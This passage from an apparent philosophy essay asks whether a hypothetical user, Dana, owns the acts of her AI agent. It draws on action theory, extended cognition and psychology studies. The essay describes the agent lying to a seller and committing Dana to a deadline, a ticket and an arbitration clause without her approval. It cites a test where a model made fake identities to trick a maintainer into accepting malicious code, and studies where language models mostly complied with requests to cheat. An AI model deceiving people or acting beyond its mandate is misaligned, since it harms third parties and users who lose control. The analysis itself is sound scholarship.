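Reko's assistant is the closest of these devices to Dana's agent, but it only suggests a reply, which Reko then sends. All of the imagined devices inform, prompt or change their users, who then act. Dana's agent sent the email itself. It didn't impair her ability to deliberate or choose freely, and she could have done both if she had known what was happening. The cases therefore support separating thinking from acting, but they don't cover a device that leaves the user's capacities intact and acts without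 drawing on them. Telakivi and colleagues say that a fair judgement of someone like Reko depends partly on whether he chose to start using the device and knew the risks. The same questions could be asked about Dana's decision to set up her agent.

### One extended agent or two working together

Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, use notation to distinguish an extended person from a team. If A is a person and E is a device, A[E] is an extended agent, in which the person acts as one individual with the device as part of her. A+E is a collective, in which the two work together. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also allow for E replacing A, and for A learning E's methods so well that she no longer needs it.

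AI-extenders are one kind of cognitive extender, defined as something outside a person that improves her thinking while the two are coupled, and whose whole benefit disappears when it is removed. Removing it may even leave her worse off than before she had it, if her own skills have declined in the meantime.

Translation software can play different roles. Someone who has a program translate a whole novel has outsourced the work. But a person who knows a little of both languages may use a program interactively for years, learning where it fails and correcting sentences that make no sense. The person and the program together translate better than either could alone, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold count this as extension. They call the extender's lack of autonomy "crucial", because otherwise the two would be collaborating. As Telakivi and colleagues explain the idea, a delivery robot is autonomous,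 while an AI-extender is a non-autonomous part of a person-and-device system that is autonomous as a whole.

Dana's agent has trouble meeting this requirement because it chose and bought the ticket by itself, which is a lot like being handed the novel. Yet Hernández-Orallo and Vold list planning, making decisions and answering emails among the abilities that AI could extend. They even include telling an assistant to let someone know that they have been fired. By their own test, some of these look like outsourcing unless the user stays closely involved. Autonomy is also much of what makes an AI agent worth having. Chai and Railton note that agency can give AI systems and their users capacities that passive systems lack.

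A defender can reply that autonomy comes in degrees, and that Dana's agent has little of it because its final goals come from her. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and calls the independence of agentic AI a myth. It argues that the kind of agency that matters for responsibility requires accountability and commitment, which software lacks, so what looks like the software's agency is human agency delegated to it. But Hernández-Orallo and Vold call a system non-autonomous when it doesn't carry out tasks on its own, and an AI agent that lacks accountability can still book a flight on its own.

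The term "delegation" also suggests that an AI agent is more a representative of its user than a part of them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a "symbiotic" form of agency, in which an AI agent stays continuously coupled to the person it acts for, but still classes this as delegated agency. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly defines delegation as giving a system the authority to carry out a task, and studies what happens when the system departs from what its user expected. An agent and its user can be closely coupled and still be two separate parties.

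The defender's claim of extension is stronger if it covers only some tasks. The same agent could be an AI-extender when Dana drafts a letter with it, but not when it shops while she is asleep. The translation example supports this, since the difference lay in how the person used the program. Premise 2 would then be true of some uses of an AI agent, but it wouldn't apply to the four test acts, because Dana took no part in any of them. *Is it Me?* treats some AI systems as extensions of the self, but it also says that agents acting on a user's behalf can displace the user's authorship and decision-making.

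Companies have a stake in whether people see an AI agent as an extension of its user, so the description is not neutral when a provider uses it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out that if people see a user as merely extended by a tool, she will plausibly remain responsible for what happens, and the developer's share of responsibility may shrink. They also expect some companies to use extended humans for jobs in which the law forbids autonomous systems. But they think that whatever a person extended by a tool creates should belong to that person, so the label could benefit Dana when her agent makes something valuable.

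### Minds and agents larger than the user

Extended cognition can also be used to argue that AI systems could have minds of their own, with no user as a component. Pellegrino and Garasic (2020) make this argument in *Artificial intelligences as extended minds. Why not?* They assume that having a mind is sufficient for moral responsibility. If minds arise from systems made up of brains and objects, they argue, there is no good reason to insist that one component must be a brain. A system made entirely of AI and its surroundings could then have a mind and be morally responsible. They present the argument as conditional on the extended mind thesis being right.

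Part of Pellegrino and Garasic's evidence still holds. Adams and Aizawa had argued that thinking happens only in the head by listing things that brains could do and consumer electronics couldn't, such as processing language, recognising faces and driving cars. Pellegrino and Garasic replied in 2020 that AI already did many of these things. But a notebook's role in Otto's memory doesn't imply that a notebook and a pencil could remember something without him. Pellegrino and Garasic also don't defend their assumption about responsibility, which is doubtful because a four-year-old has a mind but isn't fully responsible for what she does.

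If the argument works, it undermines the case for attributing the acts to Dana. An AI agent with its own mind and responsibility would be a second party, so Dana and the software would be A+E, and the false accusation would be the software's lie. A defender of extended action has to explain why the same thesis makes the software part of Dana's mind and not a separate mind.

Other philosophers attribute the action to the whole system. In *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy*, Cash (2010) argues that if thinking involves people, objects and surroundings, the intentions behind an action may belong to a wider entity of which the person is only one part. He draws on feminist accounts of autonomy, which hold that social relationships support or damage a person's ability to govern her life, and treats individual responsibility as a special case of communal responsibility.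 In *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, Hanson (2008) also assigns responsibility to combinations of people and things. He can include things because he treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility, which doesn't require intentions.

On these views, premise 3 fails because the action belongs to something larger than the person. But learning that a system including Dana promised to meet the deadline does little to help Dana's colleague. Tomczyk objects that an individual still gets the credit or blame for a decision, even though social influences may shape it. This objection accurately describes current practice, but it doesn't refute Cash and Hanson, who want to change that practice.

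Bublitz (2022), in *Might artificial intelligence become part of the person*, starts from a legal idea of persons as holders of rights who deserve special protection, and concludes that AI can become part of a person in a robust sense. This could justify treating damage to Dana's agent as an injury to her, but it wouldn't make everything the agent does her action. Her kidneys, for example, are part of her and deserve protection, though she doesn't filter blood on purpose.

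### Midtended cognition

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, offer an account in which AI can contribute to what someone intends without being either a mere tool or a second agent. Suppose you tell a colleague that Gilles Deleuze is inspiring, but you can't find the word for what is wrong with his writing. The colleague suggests "abstruse," and you agree. You already held the opinion, and you make the word yours by accepting it. Midtension happens when a generative system's contribution becomes part of how a person intentionally produces something, and the person keeps some sense of being its author. The person has to adopt what the machine contributes, not just work alongside it.

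They measure such processes by width and depth. Width is how much context the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever read or written. Depth is how finely the person's and the system's contributions are interwoven. At the shallow end, the person and the system exchange finished products or complete units. At greater depth, they combine individual words or notes, then movements the person barely notices, and eventually perhaps signals in the brain. Midtension needs more depth than an exchange of whole emails or pictures, which Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo class as conversation. Two people who each write a section of a paper and then revise the other's are also having a conversation in this sense.

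The idea goes back to Barandiaran and Almendros's *Transforming Agency* (2024), which describes someone writing on paper or at a keyboard as an extended agent. The writer produces text almost without thinking, then looks it over and keeps or changes it. Both the writing and the checking used to depend on the person, but a language model can now do either or both.

Adopting an AI's suggestion may not do much to make the resulting action the user's own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner who hesitates over the wine list until his AI glasses suggest a wine that suits the meal and his tastes. He orders it, unaware that its producer has paid for the suggestion. His sense of having chosen the wine doesn't show that the choice was fully his own. Tuning the AI to the user doesn't remove this worry, because the company that tunes it may have goals the user doesn't know about. People may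 also adopt a suggestion out of laziness, or because they fear that their own work is worse.

On these scales, Dana's agent has great width, but in the four test cases it had almost no depth. The exchange was hardly a conversation, since she had no chance to reply. Her colleague received the email before she could adopt or reject it.

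## What makes an action a person's own

The four-step argument failed because a process can belong to a person's mind without being her action. Philosophers of action have proposed three main further conditions: that she intends the act, that she endorses the motive behind it, or that she controls what produces it. They designed these tests for people acting with their own bodies, so the tests need some adapting before they apply to Dana.

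### Intention

An act is intentional only under a description. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), describes a man pumping water into the tank of a house. He is moving his arm, working a pump, refilling the tank and, because someone has poisoned the source, poisoning the people who live there. All of these descriptions are true, but he may not intend everything they describe. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father.

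For Anscombe, a person's action is intentional under a description when, and only when, a certain kind of "Why?" applies to it, the kind that asks for the person's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains that if the man replied that he wasn't aware he was pumping water, he wouldn't be pumping it intentionally. Dana would have to give the same kind of reply to her colleague, the airline and the seller. Anscombe also thought that people know what they are doing without having to observe it, whereas Dana only found out afterwards what her agent had done, as anyone else could have.

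Donald Davidson gave a well-known counterexample to the idea that people must know what they are intentionally doing. A man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once. He doesn't know whether the bottom sheets are legible, but if they are, he is making ten copies intentionally. Similarly, if Dana tells her agent to buy a ticket once the fare drops below $600, she buys it intentionally even if the agent acts while she is asleep. So her ignorance of the purchase doesn't decide the test cases. They differ from this one because she had no earlier intention to buy the ticket.

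Davidson's own view gives Dana a larger role. He held that a person is the agent of an act if she does it intentionally under at least one description, and that the act can also be described by its consequences. A man who flips a switch also turns on the light and, without meaning to, alerts a burglar. Philosophers call this the accordion effect, because one can stretch the description of an act to include more of its consequences. Dana intentionally set up an AI agent, and the consequences included a promise and an accusation. So perhaps she accused the seller without meaning to, just as the man alerted the burglar.

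Davidson thought that all the descriptions refer to a single bodily movement, since "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." In the case of the email, Dana's relevant movements were those she made when she set up the agent, perhaps months earlier. This has the strange result that she would have promised to meet the deadline before her colleague asked her to.

Davidson also recognised a limit to the accordion effect. If Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Jones may have caused Clifford's death, but he hasn't shot Clifford. If the software has intentions, Dana is in Jones's position and only caused the accusation. If it has none, it is more like the light switch, and she made the accusation herself. She didn't lie, though, because lying has to be intentional. So on this theory, the less of a mind the software has, the more of its conduct counts as Dana's.

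As in Tomczyk's wheelchair example, a wanted result can also come about in the wrong way. In one of Davidson's examples, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip, but he never chose to let go. In another, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot starts a stampede of wild pigs that tramples the enemy to death. Dana may well have wanted her money back, but the accusation got it for her in a way she never considered. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser propose requiring that events roughly follow the person's plan. By that standard, Dana didn't get the refund intentionally.

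The email does better, because plans can leave details open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman argues that people settle on a general plan, such as a holiday in Daytona Beach, and work out details like the hotel later. A reply about a deadline naturally fills in a plan to have routine matters taken care of. But in Bratman's account, people fill in their own plans, and they settle a question by forming an intention. Dana had settled who would answer her mail, but not whether to accept the deadline.

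Software that chooses its own means widens this gap. Fourie uses the term "instrumental goals" for unprogrammed goals that help a system reach its assigned one, and argues that they make it harder to attribute an AI system's acts to particular people. His main example comes from a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created several fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The fake identities were a means the model came up with, much as the accusation was in Dana's case.

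The intention test is too lenient in one respect. In one version of Anscombe's example, the man knows the water is poisoned but doesn't care, because he only wants to do his usual job and collect his pay. By her criteria, he doesn't intentionally supply poisoned water. Most people would still hold him responsible, and University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* explains that it also matters whether someone knew, or should have known, that a description was true of what he was doing. If Dana knew that her agent sometimes lied to get refunds and left it running anyway, she wouldn't have intended this lie, but that would be a poor excuse.

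### Endorsement

Harry Frankfurt emphasized how people relate to their own motives. In a 1971 essay, he described an addict who craves a drug but does not want to act on the craving. Pomona College's notes on the essay quote Frankfurt as writing that such a person can meaningfully say he is moved by "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may also have conflicting desires but has no preference about which one he acts on. On this view, an act is fully a person's own when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her.

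The accusation clearly fails this test. Dana would reject it even more firmly than the addict rejects his craving, and unlike him, she had no desire to act on. The email is harder, because she may read it and be happy with it. But Frankfurt's test is about the desire that leads a person to act, and no desire of Dana's led her to answer that message. She can only approve of the finished email, much as a football fan approves of a goal he didn't score.

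Endorsement isn't necessary either. A man who has resolved to leave the last slice of cake for his daughter may eat it while disapproving of himself, but eating it is still his action. Frankfurt could reasonably reply that it is his only in a weaker sense, but that is the sense his daughter cares about. It is also the sense in which Dana's colleague wants to know whether Dana made a promise.

Gary Watson raised a more basic objection. Frankfurt relies on desires about desires, but these are still desires, and it isn't obvious why they should represent the person better than any others. Watson suggested looking at what a person values, meaning what she judges worth doing. This suits Dana's case better, since one can ask whether the email reflects her values without looking for a desire behind it.

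In *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), Watson also distinguished two senses of responsibility, attributability and accountability. Conduct is attributable to a person, in his sense, if it expresses her own values and so reflects well or badly on her. She is accountable if others may fairly make demands on her and blame or penalise her if she falls short. Someone who gives up her ideals for a dull but secure job may have acted timidly, and the choice reflects on her, but she doesn't owe anyone an explanation. Watson's attributability is narrower than attribution, which is only a matter of whose act it was.

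Sounding like Dana is not enough to make the email attributable to her, since a skilled forger can also write a letter that is entirely in character. If she finds it hard to say no, and the agent learned this from two years of messages, the email does reveal something about her, but only because the agent has a good model of her. It doesn't follow that she was expressing herself.

We can't infer anything about Dana's honesty from the accusation. The seller can still fairly demand that she withdraw it once she finds out, because only she or someone acting for her can easily do so. If she says nothing and keeps the refund, that is her own action and does reflect on her.

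### Control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a driving lesson in a car with two sets of controls. The pupil steers to the right. If she had tried to go left, the instructor would have taken over and turned right anyway. She couldn't have made the car go anywhere else, but she did steer it. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control and argue that moral responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise.

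Guidance control depends on the mechanism that produces the act, which is usually the person's own deliberation. The mechanism must respond to reasons. It must recognise them, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense, and in at least some situation it would act on a good reason to do something else. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the person's own, because scientists could secretly implant one in someone's brain that responded to reasons perfectly well.

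A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. She must see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for what she does, and base these attitudes on her evidence. She doesn't have to do this again for each act or understand how the mechanism works. Fischer and Ravizza compare it to taking responsibility for a whole iceberg when one sees only its tip.

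They had human psychology in mind, but their account is the most promising way to show that the software's acts are Dana's own. The software responds to reasons to some extent, since it presumably wouldn't have bought the ticket if the organisers had cancelled the conference. By setting it up and letting it run, Dana arguably took responsibility for it, including the parts she couldn't see. If so, all four acts are hers. Even the accusation might count as hers, because the software only has to be able, in some other situation, to act on a reason not to lie.

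That last step relies on a weak standard, and Mele has a good counterexample to it. He imagines a man whose agoraphobia is so severe that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. The man understands why he should go to his daughter's wedding next door, and he would go outside for one sort of reason, so he seems to meet the standard. Yet he hardly seems in control when he misses the wedding. An AI agent that would give up a lie only in an equally extreme situation would also meet the standard.

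The evidence requirement is more helpful. If Dana has watched her agent answer mail sensibly for months, she has grounds for accepting responsibility for its replies, but she may have no idea how it argues about refunds. If the provider replaced the model the night before, her evidence is about the old model. That evidence might still apply if the new model is the same kind of mechanism, but Fischer and Ravizza have no general method for deciding whether it is.

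Taking responsibility also depends partly on the user's attitude. Suppose another user sets up her agent exactly as Dana did, but sincerely believes that nobody answers for what software does. She hasn't taken responsibility for the agent, so its acts wouldn't be hers. This is awkward, because a careless belief shouldn't stop the agent's acts from being hers.

If we set aside the idea that Dana adopted the mechanism, her control was modest. She started the agent but not its particular acts, and she couldn't steer or stop acts she didn't know about. The roles were reversed in the driving lesson, where the pupil steered while the instructor watched.

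### What Dana would have chosen

Suppose the agent has an excellent model of Dana and uses it to pick her flight. If someone had shown her the options that morning, she would have picked the same flight, at the same price, for the same reasons. It then seems pedantic to insist that she didn't choose it.

But predicting a choice is different from making one. Anscombe begins *Intention* with this difference. For example, "I am going to fail this exam" can express either a prediction or a plan. The difference may be that a prediction rests on evidence and an intention on reasons for acting. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* reads her as holding, at that stage of the book, that this contrast can't explain the difference on its own, but the contrast still describes Dana's case well. The agent had evidence about Dana from her past trips and messages, while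 she would have considered whether the conference was worth $600.

A choice also affects what the person who makes it has reason to do next. If Dana had decided to go, she would have had a reason to turn down other plans for that weekend. Since she hadn't, she could have agreed on the same afternoon to look after her sister's children, without changing her mind or breaking a resolution. Bratman's point that intentions settle questions applies here too, because even a perfect prediction of what someone will choose leaves the question open for that person.

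The defender's best reply is that the agent didn't match Dana's preferences by chance. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* quotes Frankfurt's remark that someone lacks free will if the match between his will and what he wants it to be is "only a happy chance". The agent chose an aisle seat because Dana likes aisle seats, and it would have chosen a window seat if she preferred those. Some philosophers use this sort of sensitivity to distinguish normal causal chains from deviant ones.

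Christopher Peacocke described a case that shows why sensitivity isn't enough. A patient's nerves no longer carry signals to his muscles, so a neurophysiologist reads his intentions from his brain and stimulates the muscles accordingly. The arm moves as the patient intends, and would have moved differently if he had intended something else. Peacocke denied that the patient is acting intentionally, because the chain runs through another person's decision. One can dispute that verdict, since the neurophysiologist might seem more like a living prosthesis. But the patient did intend the movement, whereas Dana had formed no intention to buy this ticket.

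People don't ordinarily treat a correct prediction of someone's choice as that person's choice. If a man's wife is running late and he orders the soup he knows she would pick, he ordered it, even if he is right and she is glad. Officials don't count the votes that people who stayed at home would have cast, however good the polling is. And someone who would have stolen a wallet if he had seen it isn't guilty of theft.

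What Dana would have chosen still matters, because it affects what she can complain about. If the agent bought the ticket she wanted, she has lost little except the chance to decide, and it would be petty of her to blame it for the price. What she would have chosen would also matter if she had told the agent to buy whatever it predicted she would buy. A correct prediction would then carry out her instruction, and the purchase would be intentional under the description "getting the ticket I would have picked". A wrong prediction would be a mistake in carrying out her plan. Her actual instruction, to take care of routine matters, was much vaguer.

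### Actions through brain-computer interfaces

Philosophers have already debated who owns an act performed without bodily movement through a brain-computer interface, a device that records brain signals and turns them into commands for a machine. Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, discusses Noland Arbaugh, who received Neuralink's first brain implant after eight years of paralysis. In a March 2024 livestream, he played chess on a computer by imagining the cursor moving.

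Steinert and colleagues argue that every act of this kind is non-basic, meaning that the user does it by doing something else. Arbaugh moves the cursor by imagining a movement, just as people turn on a light by pressing a switch. This extra step can introduce errors. Mehta points out that a user may imagine several movements and intend only one, while the device responds to another. She calls this the contemplation conundrum and concludes that, on some theories, the resulting movement is voluntary but unintentional.

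In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020) imagine Bob, who controls a robotic arm by vividly picturing the movement he wants. During an argument, the arm punches Alex, and Bob says he didn't mean it. This would be a weak excuse from someone with an ordinary arm, but Bob may have pictured the punch without deciding to throw it, or the device may have misread some other brain signal. Nobody yet knows precisely what distinguishes a plan from the decision to carry it out now, so designers can't build a device that reliably waits for the decision.

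Rainey and colleagues nevertheless think that society should mostly treat acts through these devices like other acts, perhaps as a complicated use of tools. They want the law to broaden its definition of an act as a "willed bodily movement", which might otherwise exclude such acts. They would hold users responsible despite imperfect control because the imperfection is predictable. They compare someone who uses such a device without needing it to someone who drives without being qualified.

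They would therefore judge two users of brain-controlled wheelchairs differently. Nina needs hers to live her life, and Rick uses his for fun. If each accidentally hits a bystander, Rick deserves more blame because he took the risk without needing to. Dana is more like Rick, unless a disability makes it hard for her to use websites herself. This part of the comparison is sound, because even if the accusation wasn't her act, she chose to rely on an agent that might go wrong, and she can be to blame for it if she should have seen the danger.

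Luck complicates this a little. *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* considers whether people who depend on such interfaces deserve more blame than others because of factors beyond their control. The same worry applies to AI agents, since two users might set up identical agents with equal care and only one of the agents might lie to a seller.

The comparison fails because the users contribute different things at the time of the action. Bob may have pictured a punch just before the arm moved, and Arbaugh imagines the cursor moving each time he plays. A device like theirs has to translate something from the user, well or badly. Dana gave her agent no thought about damaged goods to translate, so it would be pointless to look for where the signal went wrong.

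Newer interfaces may make the two cases more alike. A "smart" arm can take a goal, such as getting a cup, and work out the reach, which Rainey and colleagues compare to giving a task to an employee. They also expect devices to rely more on prediction, and some might then act before the user has decided. The more an interface does this, the weaker the case for calling its movements the user's own. For synthetic speech, they suggest letting the user hear the words and stop them before the device says them aloud, which Dana could not do with the email or the accusation.

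### The four acts compared

The tests give the same answer about the accusation, unless Dana took responsibility for everything her agent might do. They differ most on the email. For the ticket, the answer depends heavily on how much her general instruction covered. The arbitration clause raises an extra difficulty, because even people who click "I agree" themselves often intend to accept the terms without intending to give up their right to go to court.

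| Dana's act | Intention | Endorsement | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email accepting the deadline | Partly: it fits her plan to have routine mail answered, but she didn't intend this promise | She may approve of it afterwards, but no motive of hers produced it | Indirect, through setting up the agent; stronger if she had seen it handle similar mail well |
| $600 plane ticket | Doubtful: she hadn't decided to travel, and the price stretches "routine" | Possible afterwards, but a correct prediction of her choice isn't a choice | Indirect; she could have stopped it only if she had known |
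| Terms with the arbitration clause | At most, she intended to have routine website forms dealt with, not to give up going to court | Unclear, since she may have no view about arbitration | Indirect; she had no chance to read or refuse the terms |
| False accusation against the seller | No: lying was no part of her plan | No: she would reject it | Only if she took responsibility for the agent as a whole, including conduct she had no evidence about |

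## How people experience and judge acts done through AI

The philosophical tests give different answers about Dana's email, but her colleague will judge it anyway, and the seller will judge the accusation. Psychologists have begun to measure such judgments and what it feels like to act through a machine. Their results help predict what others will hold against a user and whether the user will notice that something has gone wrong. They can't settle whose act it was, because most people could be wrong about that.

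### Judging users, AI systems and developers

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies with British and American participants, partly because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. Participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts, then rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the loss and how much blame each deserved. In the first study, 50 people read that the user had only told the AI to generate money and that the AI had chosen hacking by itself. On average, they rated the AI at 80 and the user at 42 for causing the loss.

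The next study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When the user asked for the hacking, the user got more blame than the AI, 87 to 47. When the user set only the goal and the AI chose the method, the AI got more blame, 74 to 50. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no difference. The refund case resembles the version where the AI chose only the method, so people would probably blame the software more than Dana, but they would still blame her.

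In another study, the human and the AI swapped roles, and participants blamed the human more in both. A human who was told to generate money and chose to hack accounts received a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that did the same. A human who only gave the instruction received 50, compared with 26 for an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see AI as less autonomous than humans, who can more easily refuse an instruction. Participants still blamed the AI that hacked accounts far more than people would blame an ordinary tool such as a spreadsheet, so they seem to have treated it as something between a tool and a person.

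The fourth study added the AI's developer. In one version, the company had found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer severely, and about equally, in both versions. They rated the AI about the same as before but judged the user less harshly, most clearly when the user had asked only for money. They did so even though the story now said that this user had left the system unsupervised. The seller might therefore think less badly of Dana after learning that her provider had been careless.

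Finally, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the method, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the model, by 78 to 69. They rated the user's blame at 28, compared with 50 among earlier participants who had read about a single system, even though the user's conduct was the same. A user's responsibility shouldn't depend on whether a story describes the software as one system or two components, so these ratings are better evidence of how people react to a description than of what users deserve.

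All five studies concern a serious crime, and the AI didn't imitate the user in any of them. It was also clear what the human and the AI had each done, whereas the seller can't tell whether Dana or her agent wrote the accusation. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) looked at cases in which nobody can tell who made the mistake. In four studies with about 1,800 people, a two-member team at a bank mishandled loan applications, for instance by discriminating against applicants. Participants assigned a human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 if the other member was an AI than if it was a person. They did this even when they imagined being the human member themselves. The studies weren't preregistered, but their explanation, that participants thought the AI had less autonomy, matches Carro and Lagnado's. The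 seller might therefore blame Dana more than if she had a human assistant and it was just as unclear who wrote the message.

People's ratings of responsibility also don't reliably predict how much they want someone to be punished or to pay. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people considered someone who followed an AI's advice slightly more responsible than someone who followed a human's, but didn't punish the two differently. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites work by Lima and colleagues in which people held both users and developers responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

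### Credit and blame for personalized AI

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested a case closer to integration. They told 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore about Robin, who skims a finished blog post and publishes it. Robin had produced the post without AI, with a standard language model, or with a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing.

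When the post was helpful, participants in Britain, the United States and Singapore gave Robin 14 to 18 more points of credit out of 100 for using the personalized model than for using the standard one. In Britain and the United States, Robin got about as much credit for using the personalized model as for writing the post by hand. A programming error spoiled that comparison in Singapore. Some participants explained that the output drew on Robin's own past work. In China, the difference between the two models was only 5 points and not statistically significant.

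If the post contained harmful disinformation, personalization made little difference to how much participants blamed Robin. Only Chinese participants blamed Robin more for using the personalized model. The difference was 5 points, and it was no longer significant after controlling for participants' experience with AI and attitudes to technology. One American participant said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

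If people thought of a personalized model as part of Robin, we might expect blame to increase along with credit. But Robin was careless in every version of the story, so there may have been little room for more blame. Robin also published the post personally, whereas Dana never saw her agent's messages before they went out. The experiment is some reason for Dana to expect praise if her agent writes something good, but we can't tell from it how much people would blame her for the accusation.

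### Delegation and dishonesty

People may also behave differently when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a die-roll task, which psychologists often use to measure cheating. Each participant saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported, so reporting a six after rolling a two gained four cents. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or gave instructions to a simple computer program that reported for them. They had to use one of three interfaces:

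| How the reports were made | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Without a machine | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Specified what the program should report for each number | About 75% |
| Training examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

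In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues think that vague interfaces make cheating easier because people can get the benefit without spelling out the lie. But the figure for the dial is hard to compare with the others because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. The main differences remained when Köbis and colleagues looked at the size of the reported rolls instead, but that doesn't rule out careless choices.

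In a further experiment, 390 people instructed agents in ordinary language, as Dana does. About a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. The difference was much larger in how the agents responded. Across this die-roll task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out roughly 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now very old, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how Dana's agent would behave. But the result supports the earlier objection to comparing an AI agent with a chief of staff, who might refuse to lie.

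The experiments measured what people asked for, not how responsible they felt. Köbis and colleagues did ask about moral emotions, but the answers showed no clear pattern. The results still matter for moral responsibility, because a person can be to blame for keeping an instruction vague to avoid asking outright for a lie. Dana's instruction was just as vague, but she gave it to save time on routine matters and had no lie in mind.

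### The feeling of having done something

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. Psychologists distinguish the immediate feeling of agency from the judgement people make afterwards. To measure the feeling, researchers often use intentional binding, the tendency to experience a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. Participants estimate the interval between the two, and underestimates suggest a feeling of agency.

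Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used this method to study what happens when a computer acts on someone's instruction. In their second experiment, which had 47 participants after exclusions, a key press made a computer say "left" or "right", and a ghost on the screen then moved that way to gain or lose points. In some rounds participants chose the direction with the arrow keys, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer picked at random. Whichever key they pressed, their time estimates suggested that they felt agency over the computer's spoken command but not over the ghost's movement. But when asked who had caused the movement, participants mostly said they had when they chose the direction, and mostly said they hadn't when they pressed the space bar.

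Dana's general instruction was more like pressing the space bar, so she might say that she didn't cause the ticket purchase. But her agent used what it knew about her rather than choosing at random, and the experiment didn't test whether that would change her answer. The intervals in the experiment also lasted less than a second, whereas Dana may have given her instruction months before the purchase. According to *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, most research in this field has focused on bodily movements and their effects. The question about Dana, however, is mainly about decisions.

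People can also feel that they are doing something when they aren't. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Wegner and others in which each participant wore a smock, and an experimenter standing behind reached forward through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, especially if they heard each movement announced in advance. The ghost experiment suggests that people can lack this feeling about a result they chose. If Dana read the email to her colleague and felt that she had written it, her feeling would be weak evidence that the promise was hers.

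Research on writing with AI suggests that personalization strengthens this sense of ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), people felt less ownership of texts they wrote with AI suggestions than of an email they wrote without help. Matching the suggestions to their style restored only some of that ownership. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. People tended to feel that work was theirs if they had led the process or rewritten the result, but not if they had merely approved the AI's suggestions. Some felt strong ownership of projects they couldn't have completed without AI, because the vision was their own. These findings wouldn't help Dana claim the four acts, since she didn't even approve them.

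*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports that people often publicly claim authorship of AI-generated text that they don't feel they own. *Owning what one did not make* therefore separates feeling that one owns a work from feeling answerable for it and from being blamed for it by others. It adds that someone who had little influence over a text still has to check it before publishing it.

In most of this research, people see the text before anyone else does, but *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied an agent that acted for its users, as Dana's does. Twenty computer science students gave an AI agent five everyday tasks, including writing and sending an email to a professor from a test account. They trusted the agent least on the email task, rating it 3.1 out of 5. Students who considered the agent's work successful could still be unhappy that it had acted without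 showing them first, so a good result evidently didn't make the act feel authorized. The paper calls this unhappiness "delegation regret". The group was small and new to such agents, and the agent had no history with them, so the finding may not apply to someone whose agent has learned from two years of her messages.

### Avatars that speak for their users

AI avatars might make it harder for people to tell their own contributions from a machine's. *Is it Me?* describes ProxyMe, a virtual-reality prototype that rewords what the user says and can speak the result in a clone of the user's voice. The designers cite earlier research in which people mistook AI-generated content for their own. They expect that users may at first disown a bad result by saying "It wasn't me!", but may gradually lose track of which words were theirs.

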